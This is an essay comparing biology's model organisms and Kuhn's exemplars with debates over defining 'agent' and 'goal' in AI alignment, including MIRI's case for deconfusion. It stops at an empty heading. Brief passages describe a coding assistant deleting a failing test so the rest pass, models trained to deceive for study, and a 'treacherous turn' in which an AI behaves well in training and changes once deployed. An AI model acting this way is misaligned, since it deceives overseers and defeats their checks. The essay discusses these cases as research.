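# Model organisms as shared examples for concepts without definitions, in biology and in AI alignment

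## Model organisms, and fixing a concept by example

A model organism is a species that many laboratories study intensively because they expect their findings to hold for other species. Familiar examples are the fruit fly, the house mouse, baker's yeast and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Biologists learned much of what they know about heredity from these few species without agreeing on what a gene is.

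Thomas Hunt Morgan's work shows how far geneticists could get without agreeing on what a gene was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* recounts how, from about 1910, Morgan and a group of students at Columbia University bred fruit flies, recorded which traits the offspring inherited together, and used the frequencies to map the order of the genes and the relative distances between them. Morgan received the 1933 Nobel Prize for showing that genes lie along chromosomes, the threadlike structures that carry a cell's hereditary material. Yet in the Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine* (1934), Morgan said, "There is no consensus of opinion amongst geneticists as to what the genes are", a remark quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine. Geneticists disagreed about whether genes were real or fictitious, and Morgan added that for breeding experiments it made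 no difference. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Gene* concludes that genetics never produced one generally accepted definition.

One explanation is that geneticists shared examples, though not a definition. They worked on the same flies, often the same strains, and could tell when they were talking about the same thing. If this is right, other fields with unclear central concepts might copy the method. Artificial intelligence research is a candidate, since much of it relies on the words "agent" and "goal", which have no generally accepted definitions.

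### What makes a species a model organism

The practice is older than the term "model organism". The philosophers of science Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli searched the scientific literature and found that the term was not in common use as recently as the late 1980s (*What's so special about model organisms?*, 2011). It spread with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human DNA sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), a 1990 US government report on the project featured *E. coli*, yeast, the fruit fly, the mouse and a roundworm. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, designated an official set of eight: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, frog, roundworm, social amoeba and budding yeast.

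The NIH later added a plant, the chicken, the water flea and two more fungi to its list. In January 2009, its web page *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research* listed thirteen organisms. *E. coli* was not among them, although few biologists would deny that it is a model organism, so the list makes a poor definition. The list still mattered, because a place on it brought status and, according to the NIH's own later figures, projects that used model organisms won grants more often than the average application.

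In *Model Organisms* (2020), Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish a laboratory species' *representational scope* from its *representational target*. The scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers extend their results, and the target is the set of phenomena they use the species to study. For example, anatomists have studied breathing in frogs since the seventeenth century because a frog's lungs are simpler than a mammal's but have a comparable basic structure. Here the target is respiration and the scope is mammals.

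Many useful laboratory species are narrow in either scope or target. Biologists study the red-eared terrapin to learn how turtle shells develop, and such results rarely apply far beyond close relatives. Dogs are useful for studying behaviour and disease, but their large genome and slow breeding make them awkward for genetics. For Ankeny and Leonelli, a model organism has both a wide scope and a wide target. Biologists used the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, to identify key genes that regulate programmed cell death, the orderly process by which an organism disposes of some of its own cells, and then found corresponding genes in other animals, including humans. Researchers also study development and physiology in *C. elegans*, and they can combine their results because they all study the same animal.

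The wide scope is partly an assumption, which biologists justify by conservation, meaning that different species have kept a gene or mechanism they inherited from a common ancestor. But a mechanism may have changed since then, so Ankeny and Leonelli insist that each extension to another species needs its own evidence.

A model organism also has a research community around it. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), describe how Morgan's group began by catching flies on window sills and in back yards. Within a few years most of the flies came from laboratory stocks. The group bred standard strains, so that a result in one laboratory would mean the same in another, and designed special bottles and crossing schemes for handling them. Fly researchers today can switch on almost any gene at a chosen stage and place in the animal. Dearden (2025), in *Why just fly?*,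 counts the free exchange of fly lines, reagents and unfinished results among the main reasons for the field's success. Maintaining all this costs money, and Bilder and Irvine (2017), in *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem*, worried in particular about stable funding for the databases.

Ankeny and Leonelli call such a package of stocks, databases, skills, norms and funding a *repertoire*, and they count a species as a model organism only if its research community has the whole package. This excludes planarian flatworms and axolotls (a kind of salamander), despite their long histories in the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Model Organisms* uses the term more loosely, for any organism that researchers use as a model of something else. The strict usage is more helpful for questions about concepts, because an example can fix a word's meaning only for people who share that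 example. Stock centres and standard strains give researchers the same organisms to work with.

Four species matter most for the story of the gene and the cell:

- *E. coli* is a bacterium of the human gut. It multiplies fast, eats almost anything and is easy to alter genetically, and Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, calls it the best understood organism on the planet. Biologists first understood simple forms of gene regulation, the switching of genes on and off, in this species.
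- Budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is the single-celled fungus of bakers and brewers. Unlike a bacterium it keeps its DNA in a nucleus, as human cells do, and at least 30% of the human genes that cause disease have a yeast counterpart, according to *Yeast Chronological Lifespan* (2022). Work on it contributed to the 2001 Nobel Prize for discoveries about the cell cycle, the sequence of steps by which a cell grows and divides.
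- *Drosophila melanogaster*, the fruit fly, reached Morgan through the entomologist Frank Lutz. Morgan had little space and wanted something cheaper than mice, as *Drosophila melanogaster: How and Why It Became a Model Organism* (2025) explains.
- The mouse, *Mus musculus*, is the one mammal of the four. By the middle of the twentieth century researchers were using inbred strains, whose members are nearly identical genetically, to study cancer and other human diseases as well as heredity.

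### Standing for a group and standing in for a target

In *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, the biologist Jessica Bolker (2009) distinguishes two roles for model organisms. An *exemplar* represents a larger group, and a *surrogate* substitutes for one specific target that is hard to study directly. The zebrafish is an exemplar when developmental biologists use it to learn how vertebrate embryos form. A mouse strain with a version of a human disease is a surrogate for patients when medical researchers test a drug on it. The mouse can also be an exemplar if the question is about mammals or vertebrates in general.

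A surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, in the respects under study, but need not resemble it in other ways. Nobody can reproduce the whole of schizophrenia in a rodent, for example, so psychiatric researchers study a measurable component, such as poor working memory, even where its connection to the underlying illness is uncertain. An exemplar, by contrast, has to be typical of its group. That is harder to check, because most of the group's members may be species that nobody has examined.

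Ankeny and Leonelli object that the distinction does not divide model organisms cleanly. They argue that flies, worms and yeast often do both jobs, and that the contrast draws attention away from the many species besides humans to which biologists apply the results. This seems right about species, but the distinction still works for single inferences. A researcher can extend a finding in mice to mammals or to human patients, and each requires different evidence.

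"Exemplar" can also mean an agreed clear case from which people learn to apply a concept to new cases, a sense that comes mostly from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. This is the sense that matters for concepts without definitions, and "representative" is a plainer word for what Bolker meant. An organism could be a good exemplar without being representative. For example, students might learn well what counts as a gene from a fly whose chromosomes later turned out to be odd for an insect.

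### Three ways to settle what a word applies to

Suppose a newcomer at an orchard has to learn which peaches are ripe. The head picker could define ripeness by necessary and sufficient conditions, which are conditions that all ripe fruits meet and nothing else does. For instance, a fruit is ripe if and only if its seeds are mature and its flesh has finished softening and sweetening. A correct definition settles every case in advance, including fruits that the picker has never seen, but it is hard to get right. This one wrongly excludes every banana in the shops, since those have no mature seeds.

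The picker could instead hand over a gauge that pushes a small plunger into the flesh, with the rule that any peach below a certain reading is ripe. This is an *operational criterion*, a procedure for deciding whether a word applies without defining what it refers to. Two people with the same gauge will nearly always agree, which is an advantage over arguing about what ripeness is. But the test would also pass a rotten peach and fail a ripe watermelon. The reading is a reliable guide to ripeness only for the range of fruit on which someone has checked it.

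The picker could also hold up a peach that everyone in the orchard calls ripe, with a green one beside it, and ask the newcomer to sort the crate by likeness. Nobody needs a theory of ripeness for this, and children seem to learn many words in roughly the same way. But the newcomer can't tell from one peach which features matter. They might sort by red cheeks, which depend a great deal on the variety and on how much sun the fruit had, when the change in background colour from green to yellow is a better guide. More examples help, and so does a week's work beside people who already sort well, but two learners may still disagree about a nectarine.

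In practice people mix these methods, as geneticists did. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined "gene" in 1909, meant the word to express only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism. That is far too little for a definition, but geneticists could use breeding experiments as a test and the fly stocks as clear cases.

Other fields also work from cases. Creager, Lunbeck and Wise, in *Science without laws* (2007), compare biology's model systems with Athenian democracy in political theory and with the Prisoner's Dilemma in game theory, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Scholars keep returning to such cases and reinterpreting them, and they generalize from similarities between cases rather than deducing claims from a law. Creager and colleagues also ask when an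 example's peculiarities start to make it less useful. The orchard would have this problem if the head picker had only ever held up one unusual variety.

### "Agent" and "goal"

*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their designers or users intend. It is most pressing for *agentic* systems, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards some outcome. A coding assistant is agentic if it reads a bug report, searches the files, edits one, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail, unlike a program that translates a sentence and stops. If the assistant deletes the failing test so that all the remaining ones pass, it has done something its user did not want, and it is natural to say that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

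Much of the argument about alignment consists of sentences like that one, yet neither "agent" nor "goal" has an agreed definition. People disagree about whether a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, and whether a chess program wants to win or only computes moves that tend to win. With a language model, it can be unclear whether the candidate agent is the trained network, one conversation with it, or the character it plays in that conversation.

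Geneticists kept working despite borderline cases that were just as awkward. Alignment researchers might likewise pick a few systems that everyone counts as agents and study them closely, leaving the definition of "agent" for later. This would work only if such systems exist and what researchers learn from them also holds for other systems, including ones that do not exist yet.

In AI research, "model organism" usually means an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, for example to deceive its users, so that they can study the misbehaviour and try out remedies. Calling it an "AI model organism" helps avoid confusion with the biological term. Such a model is more like a mouse strain bred to have a disease than like Morgan's flies, because it stands in for a dangerous system that researchers do not have or would rather not build. It may be a good surrogate for studying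 deception even if it is doubtful whether it counts as an agent.

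## The view that shared examples can replace a definition

Kuhn explains in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* that he turned to shared examples because he could not find enough shared rules to explain why members of the scientific communities he studied as a historian agreed on most professional questions. The members did share a stock of solved problems, and Kuhn concluded that these explained much of what philosophers had attributed to rules and definitions. He had called these solved problems "paradigms" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but one reader counted at least twenty-two senses of that word in the book, so he renamed them "exemplars".

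Kuhn claims that people can apply a concept correctly, and know something about the world by doing so, without having even an unconscious definition of it. This goes further than the widely accepted view that examples help beginners.

### Ducks, geese and swans

Kuhn imagines a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds, and robins in particular. His father points out a swan. Johnny then points to another bird and calls it a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. Johnny identifies the next swan correctly, but his next "goose" is a duck, and his father corrects him again. After a few more tries, Johnny can tell swans, geese and ducks apart as well as his father can.

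Kuhn proposes that the walk has changed how Johnny sees birds. At first the differences between one swan and another stood out as much as the differences between swans and geese. By the end Johnny notices the length and curve of the neck and overlooks other features, so swans look alike to him. He can also draw conclusions from the labels, such as that a goose may bite, but he may be unable to say what a swan is.

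Kuhn had begun to model this process on a computer. The machine receives a string of *n* digits for each bird, transforms each digit by some function, and treats the results as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The distance between two points measures how different the two birds seem. Before training, the ducks, geese and swans lie mixed together. If someone tells the machine which birds belong together, it can adjust the functions until the three kinds form separate clusters. This requires a teacher to supply the labels and birds that really do fall into groups.

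A philosopher could now try to write down Johnny's rule by drawing a boundary around each cluster. If the boundaries are tight, the next obvious swan may fall outside them. If they are loose enough to fill the whole space, the rule leaves out Johnny's knowledge that there are no birds halfway between swans and geese. A compromise works for a while, but each new swan changes the shape of its cluster, so the philosopher may have to redraw the boundary. Many rules fit all the birds Johnny has seen but classify other birds differently.

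The same thing can happen in physics. Ohm's law states that current equals voltage divided by resistance. Suppose one physicist defines resistance as voltage divided by current, and another defines it as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring resistance. Both definitions fit every past measurement, so the evidence favours neither. Then an experimenter tries higher voltages than anyone has used and finds that the ratio of voltage to current changes. The first physicist concludes that the resistance has changed, because the law is true by definition, while the second concludes that the law has broken down. The two would go on to do different research. I think this is the best argument for delay, because it shows that an early definition can commit a field to an answer before anyone has reason to choose it.

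### Learning a law from solved problems

Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. Kuhn says they nearly always get stuck setting up the equations. Newton's second law, *f = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration), is only a sketch of the equation a student needs. For a falling stone it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *s* is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle *θ* from the vertical, it becomes *mg* sin *θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. Someone who can recite *f = ma* still has to work out which force and which acceleration matter. In Kuhn's account, students learn to do this by seeing the new problem as like one they have already solved.

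Kuhn finds the same pattern in the history of mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and learned to see this motion as similar to the swing of a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Huygens then treated a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out, as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli modeled water escaping from a tank on Huygens's pendulum, which let him find the speed of the jet without using Newton's laws.

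In *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?*, Bird (2012) gathers later evidence that people do think this way. Chi and colleagues found in 1981 that experts group physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices group them by the kinds of object involved. Artificial neural networks learn to recognise faces and speech from examples. But Bird also mentions the art historian Max Friedländer, who claimed to recognise a painter at a glance. Only about half of his attributions have held up. Training by example can produce confidence as well as skill, and telling the two apart requires an independent check.

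Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance* makes Kuhn's account easier to believe. Board games, ball games and card games need not share any one feature that makes them all games. Their features overlap, as some relatives may share a nose and others a walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* draws a similar comparison. People see a likeness between relatives without applying rules, and nobody calls them irrational for it. If "agent" is a word of this sort, people may use it well even though a search for the one feature that all agents share will fail.

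### Referring to something before knowing what it is

Fool's gold, or iron pyrites, looks like gold to most people. On Kuhn's account, a community that had learned the word "gold" from examples might have used it for both until somebody learned to see a difference. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued instead that the nature of the sample determines what the word applies to, whether or not anyone can recognise that nature.

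In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1972) imagines people naming gold by pointing at some items. Gold is the substance that all, or almost all, of those items are made of. The people need not know that this substance is the element with atomic number 79. If it is, then pyrites was never gold, even when nobody could tell the two apart. People could also be wrong about gold's most obvious features. If its yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, the newspapers would announce that gold is really blue, not that there is no gold.

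Putnam (1973) makes the point in *Meaning and Reference* with a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that its rivers and seas contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, which looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the formula of their liquid. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts about "water", but one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Something is water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around here have called water, and chemists may take a long time to find out whether it is.

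Speakers also rely on one another. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people can tell the difference. The sample need not be perfect either. If a few pieces of pyrite are mixed in with the gold, chemists can discard them later. If the sample is thoroughly mixed, Kripke says, people may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they may drop the word. Features that everyone noticed at first may also turn out to be peculiar to the original sample, as might happen to biologists who have looked at only one species of fly.

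Philosophers of biology saw that this could explain how geneticists kept talking about the same thing while their theories changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Burian's example of William Bateson, who gave genetics its name. Bateson wrongly thought that a recessive trait appeared when some hereditary factor was missing, and he rejected the theory that genes lie on chromosomes. Yet he could argue about that theory with Morgan's group, who accepted it, and the argument makes sense only if both sides were talking about genes. If the definition of a gene had included either side's theory, they would have been talking about different things. Johannsen's deliberately vague "something" in the reproductive cells was compatible with both theories.

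"Agent" could work in the same way. Suppose researchers point to a person, a dog and a coding assistant that keeps trying until the tests pass, and use "agent" for whatever these share that explains how they act. If they do share such a thing, people with rival theories of agency can refer to it now and find out later what it is. A chatbot that only echoed the language of people pursuing goals might turn out to lack it, just as fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance.

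But Kripke's account works only if the examples share an underlying structure. Kuhn's could still hold if agents turned out to have no more in common than games do, but Kripke's could not, because he explicitly rejects the idea that a word like "tiger" applies to whatever has enough of a cluster of familiar features. Judith Crane distinguishes the natural kinds that this theory of reference needs, which have a structure for the word to refer to directly, from the kinds that scientists use to make inferences and explain things. "Gene" has been useful in explanation, but that doesn't mean it names one hidden structure, as "gold" does, and the same is true of "agent".

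### Concepts that biologists leave open

Some biological concepts are useful although biologists disagree about which things they cover. An evolutionary novelty is a qualitatively new trait, such as the fins of fish or the limbs of the first four-legged animals. Brigandt writes in *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?* that biologists have proposed competing definitions and that the clearest examples have become doubtful. Fingers and toes seemed entirely new, for instance, until researchers found related patterns of gene activity in the fins of fish. Brigandt thinks these disputes matter little, because the concept's main use is to set a research agenda. It leads biologists to ask how such structures arose, and it brings together people who study fossils, embryos and genes.

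Brigandt adds that classifying things does require a precise definition. Someone studying how limbs evolved can leave open whether fingers are strictly novel, but someone counting the novelties in a group of animals has to decide. Similarly, the word "agent" can guide research into why some AI systems persist in the face of obstacles, and it can also appear in a rule that requires extra safeguards for agents. Examples may be enough for the research, but people applying the rule would want to know exactly which systems it covers.

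Imprecision can also help specialists work together. The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger describes the gene as a *boundary concept*, a term that is fuzzy even though particular groups may use it quite precisely. A geneticist who breeds flies and a biochemist who studies DNA can each have their own useful meaning of "gene" and still exchange results. They might exchange fewer results if one had to adopt the other's meaning first.

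Model organisms are an obvious source of shared examples, and Levy and Currie compare them to Kuhn's paradigms. They mention the sequencing of the *E. coli* genome, published in 1997, which helped set the standard for how much of a genome a project had to cover and how to organise and present the data. This example gives only limited support to the view that shared examples can replace a definition, because the project showed biologists what good sequencing looked like but did not show them what a gene is. Levy and Currie also consider a model organism's role as a paradigm only indirectly related to generalising from it to other organisms.

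Rouse (2007) makes a much bolder claim in a draft address, *Experimental systems and conceptual understanding*. He argues that Morgan's flies, together with the standard stocks and the methods for crossing them, gave the word "gene" most of its content. Before then a gene was little more than a guess about heredity. Within the fly system, a claim about one gene had definite consequences for others. If the gene for a mutant eye colour was not on the fourth chromosome, it was on another, or more than one gene was responsible. Geneticists could test these alternatives, so they knew what they were claiming even without an agreed account of what a gene was made of. Rouse also holds that such a system need not be typical of the things it helps people understand.

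### One sample, many kinds

If someone points at a horse and says "that is what I mean by *blick*", the word might apply to horses, to all mammals or to anything with a backbone. Pointing alone cannot determine which, and neither can the horse's underlying nature, since the horse belongs to all three kinds.

The philosopher Peter Geach raised a similar problem about proper names. Someone who points at Richard Nixon and says "Nixon" might mean his nose, so the speaker has to add "that man". Kripke replied that the name can still work if the added word is wrong. If we took Dobbin for a horse and it turned out to belong to another species, it would still be Dobbin. He also replied that people who pick up the name later need not know which word the first speaker added. For "blick", this means a rough hint is enough. Putnam gives such a hint when he points to a glass and says "this *liquid* is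 water". Contrasting examples also help. If a cow is a blick and a lizard is not, the word probably means something like "mammal".

I think these replies work, but they give up the idea that examples are enough by themselves. Geneticists' use of "gene" shows what remains unsettled. In Philip Kitcher's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, early geneticists may have been referring to any piece of a chromosome that makes a difference to an inherited trait, while molecular biologists may have meant the templates from which cells make working molecules. Only some of those pieces are templates. Marcel Weber calls this *floating reference*. He argues that what "gene" referred to kept shifting as biologists adopted new methods and organisms, because evolution has produced genetic material that they can divide up in several legitimate ways. Shared examples kept biologists' work connected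 through these shifts but did not give "gene" one permanent meaning.

The problem is worse for "agent". A coding assistant is a language model, a commercial product, a program that edits files, and perhaps also a thing with goals. To say which of these matters, a researcher needs a hint like Putnam's "liquid". The natural hint, "a thing that pursues goals", is less helpful because people disagree about what pursuing a goal is, whereas Putnam's listeners could already recognize a liquid.

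### Similar in what respect?

Any two things are alike in some way. A swan is white like a snowball and floats on water like a rowing boat. An instruction to treat new cases like the old ones therefore gives no guidance until someone says which similarities count. Once someone does, they have supplied a rule, and the examples are only practice in applying it.

Kuhn raises this objection himself. He answers that people can see two things as alike before they can say how, and can look for criteria afterwards if they want them. Johnny's father never tells him in what respect the birds are alike, but corrects enough of his mistakes that Johnny starts noticing their necks. It is hard to deny that people learn this way, since they recognise their friends' faces every day but cannot describe them well enough for a stranger to recognise them.

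The answer does depend on the father, who can already tell a goose from a swan. Kuhn says that Johnny was taught the three kinds and did not discover them. So the story explains how a community passes on a concept it already has, but it explains much less about where the concept came from. Alignment researchers who disagree about whether a chess program has goals have nobody like the father to correct them.

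Rouse tries to fill this gap with experiments. In his view, appealing to similarity doesn't help a new field, because the field has not yet worked out in which respects things can be compared. He borrows an example from Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers containing different fluids gave different readings, and no one could settle the matter by deciding that one of them was right by definition. The disagreements led people to the idea of a temperature that none of the instruments measured perfectly, and they improved the instruments by making them agree more closely. This work established temperature as a respect in which things could be compared, but it could have failed. There might have been no single scale on which the different fluids could agree, and people could find out only by trying.

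### A version for alignment

One proposal is that alignment researchers start from a few agents they agree to use as examples and leave the definition for later. This report reconstructs that proposal from geneticists' practice and these philosophers' arguments, and it is not the published position of a named researcher.

The arguments suggest that laboratories should work on the same versions of the same systems, as fly geneticists did with their standard strains. Laboratories should also agree on clear non-agents, because Johnny learned as much from the geese as from the swans. They should expect the list of examples to change. If two of the chosen systems turned out to pursue their goals by quite different means, researchers could decide that there are two kinds of agent, as Kripke's miners might decide that there are two kinds of gold.

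Supporters of this approach can fairly say that it lets people with rival theories work together and avoids committing them to a definition that the next system might overturn. The approach would be hard to sustain if the clear cases shaded gradually into the clear non-cases. Kuhn admits that if Johnny had met a series of birds filling the gap between swans and geese, he would have needed a definition to separate the two. AI developers can build such intermediate cases on purpose, for instance by giving a chatbot a little more memory, a few more tools and more time to work on its own.

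## The view that alignment needs a theory of agency first

Shared examples may be enough while researchers study systems that resemble them. In 2018 and 2019, several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that alignment researchers cannot count on that resemblance. The AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet, and may differ from today's in ways that nobody knows how to describe. The people at MIRI wanted researchers to work out what agency is before anyone builds such systems.

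### Deconfusion

Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, calls this kind of work *deconfusion*, which roughly means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Soares could think about infinity clearly by twenty because Georg Cantor and others had worked out better concepts. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off with none left over, so adding eight items to an infinite list leaves its size unchanged, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer.

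Soares thinks "optimization" and "aiming" are still about as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a chess or Go board, which is one reason not to fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they have. Some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot require a correct picture of the universe, since ancient people reasoned well without knowing any physics. A hunter-gatherer's ideas about a forest full of spirits seem to represent reality in a way that a chessboard does not, and Soares cannot say why. People can easily tell these two cases apart, but they don't know what to look for in a new one.

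Soares also gives an example from the history of physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations, and the field then advanced quickly. But here too, as in genetics, the theory came after long work on cases.

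Soares answers that alignment researchers have a deadline. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding of intelligence, and developers could reach very capable AI the same way before anyone understands it. Geneticists had time to wait for a theory. The deadline is a good reason to want a theory before people build very powerful AI, but not to put off studying cases until the theory arrives. Soares does not suggest putting them off, and MIRI's new research in 2018 included building software to test its researchers' intuitions.

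### Aiming for the Moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes the case in a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither Newton's mechanics nor calculus. Alfonso expects pilots to reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and correcting their course on the way. Beth, whose institute shares MIRI's initials, thinks nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. She is trying to work out how an ideal cannon could fire a cannonball that circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever.

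Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she works on the cannonball problem because anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find it easy, and nobody can solve it yet.

Beth wants a plan definite enough for someone else to find the mistake in it, not a proof that Alfonso's rocket will arrive. When she asks him to sketch the rocket's path, he answers that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. That answer is too vague to refute, so nobody can improve on it. She would give even an idea that seems extremely solid only about an 85% chance, and only in good conditions.

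One reply, *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, accepts that Newtonian mechanics would help a Moon mission but points out that engineers had many other problems to solve. Beth could agree, since she expects engineers to design the rockets. A more serious difficulty is that readers already know that simple laws of motion exist. Agency may have no such laws, and the analogy cannot show that it does.

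### The argument in four steps

None of the MIRI texts sets out the argument in exactly this form, but between them they give reasons for each step:

1. Alignment methods must work on AI systems more capable than any that researchers have studied.
2. A concept learned from examples is reliable only for cases close to those examples.
3. If researchers misjudge a very capable system, they may be unable to correct the error.
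4. So the concepts behind alignment methods must rest on a theory that says why they apply.

Developers keep building more capable systems, and few people would dispute that alignment methods must work on them. Researchers now have closer examples than Soares had in 2018. A coding assistant reasons about much more than a game board, though it may still be a poor guide to far more capable systems.

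Evolution shows how examples can mislead. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the desires it produced led them to do so fairly reliably until people invented birth control. Someone who had watched only early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We cannot understand its code, so we can only watch what it prints. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program is safe, we would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay among programs of the same length. That delay grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no feasible amount of watching would be enough.

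This is a worst case, and certainty is a lot to ask. Biologists learn from flies without being able to rule out every exception. But Demski and Garrabrant have a reason to take the worst case seriously. A capable AI might notice that it is in training, behave well so that its developers keep it, and stop behaving well once they deploy it. They call this a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Flies do not try to deceive geneticists. If an AI system might try to deceive researchers, they have less reason to trust the examples they collect in tests.

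The possibility of an error that nobody can correct matters most to the argument. Beth worries that steering fins will stop working once a rocket is high enough, so a pilot who is badly off course could not turn round as an aeroplane can. When Alfonso asks why, she puts the question off, so the dialogue states the worry without defending it. In the later *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough AI could become so powerful that people could not switch it off and try again.

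If developers can find and fix errors while their systems improve gradually, they can extend a concept a little at a time and check it on each new system, much as biologists check a finding from one species in the next. A theory looks far more attractive if one serious error could be irreversible. But a theory also rests on cases people have already examined, and it can fail outside them. Newton's laws were accurate enough to reach the Moon but gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. The best answer for MIRI's side is that a good theory states its assumptions, so people can check whether a new system meets them before relying on the theory.

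### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

The best-developed theory of an ideal agent assumes that the agent is outside the world it acts on, which is true of no real agent. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, changes it only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and other things in it can predict or alter her.

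Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, describes Alexei well. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and it drops programs that do not fit what it has seen. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later. No computer could run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant do not hold that against it, since an idealisation can still explain things. Their objection is that AIXI stands outside every world it considers. Emmy faces at least four questions that do not arise for it:

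- What would happen if I did something that I know I will not do?
- How should I reason when the real world is too big to be one of my hypotheses?
- If I improve myself or build a smarter successor, how do I make sure that my goals survive?
- Could one part of me be working against the rest?

The question about successors is close to the alignment problem, because developers who build an AI smarter than themselves are in Emmy's position. Some reasonable-looking agents fail on the question about actions one will not take, although it sounds easier. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10, has access to its own code, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of what each choice would pay. If it proves that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the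 $10 it gets nothing."

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The program finds it, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
2. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the program does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the program can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem states that anyone who can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true can also prove *P*.
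5. Given enough time, then, the program proves *P* and takes the $5.

Using probabilities does not solve the problem. If the program is certain that it will not take the $10, that choice has probability zero, and calculating its consequences means dividing zero by zero. Programmers could make the agent act at random occasionally so that it learns the consequences of each action. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not hold a random theft against the applicant, because nobody could have predicted it, but would not hire an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. An agent that learned only from its random thefts could therefore be wrong about what would happen if it adopted that policy.

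People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real AI systems to pass it up. But they think the puzzle shows that nobody yet understands what choosing is. They also think developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems with such incomplete concepts.

AIXI can also serve as a warning against defining agency too early. Accepting it as the definition would have built a sharp line between agent and world into the whole subject. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* describes the temptation to rush out a mathematical definition and study it without checking that it fits the original idea. The post's example is its writer's own earlier work on goal-directedness. Supporters of theory can reply that AIXI is precise enough for people to see exactly where it fails, whereas a vague account could have been stretched to fit Emmy too. But people still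 have to check where it fails. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails.

The $5 puzzle raises another doubt about putting theory first. Even before anyone had a theory of choice, everyone could see that the program should take the $10. So deconfusion also starts from clear cases that people agree on. Its supporters can answer that they use their examples differently from how Johnny used his swans and geese. They know everything about a toy problem, so they can trace why a way of reasoning fails, and one failure is enough to reject a proposed theory. Nobody can yet trace a coding assistant's decisions so completely. Both sides need examples,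 but they disagree about whether to prefer ones simple enough to understand fully or ones that resemble the systems people build.

### Progress on the theory since 2018

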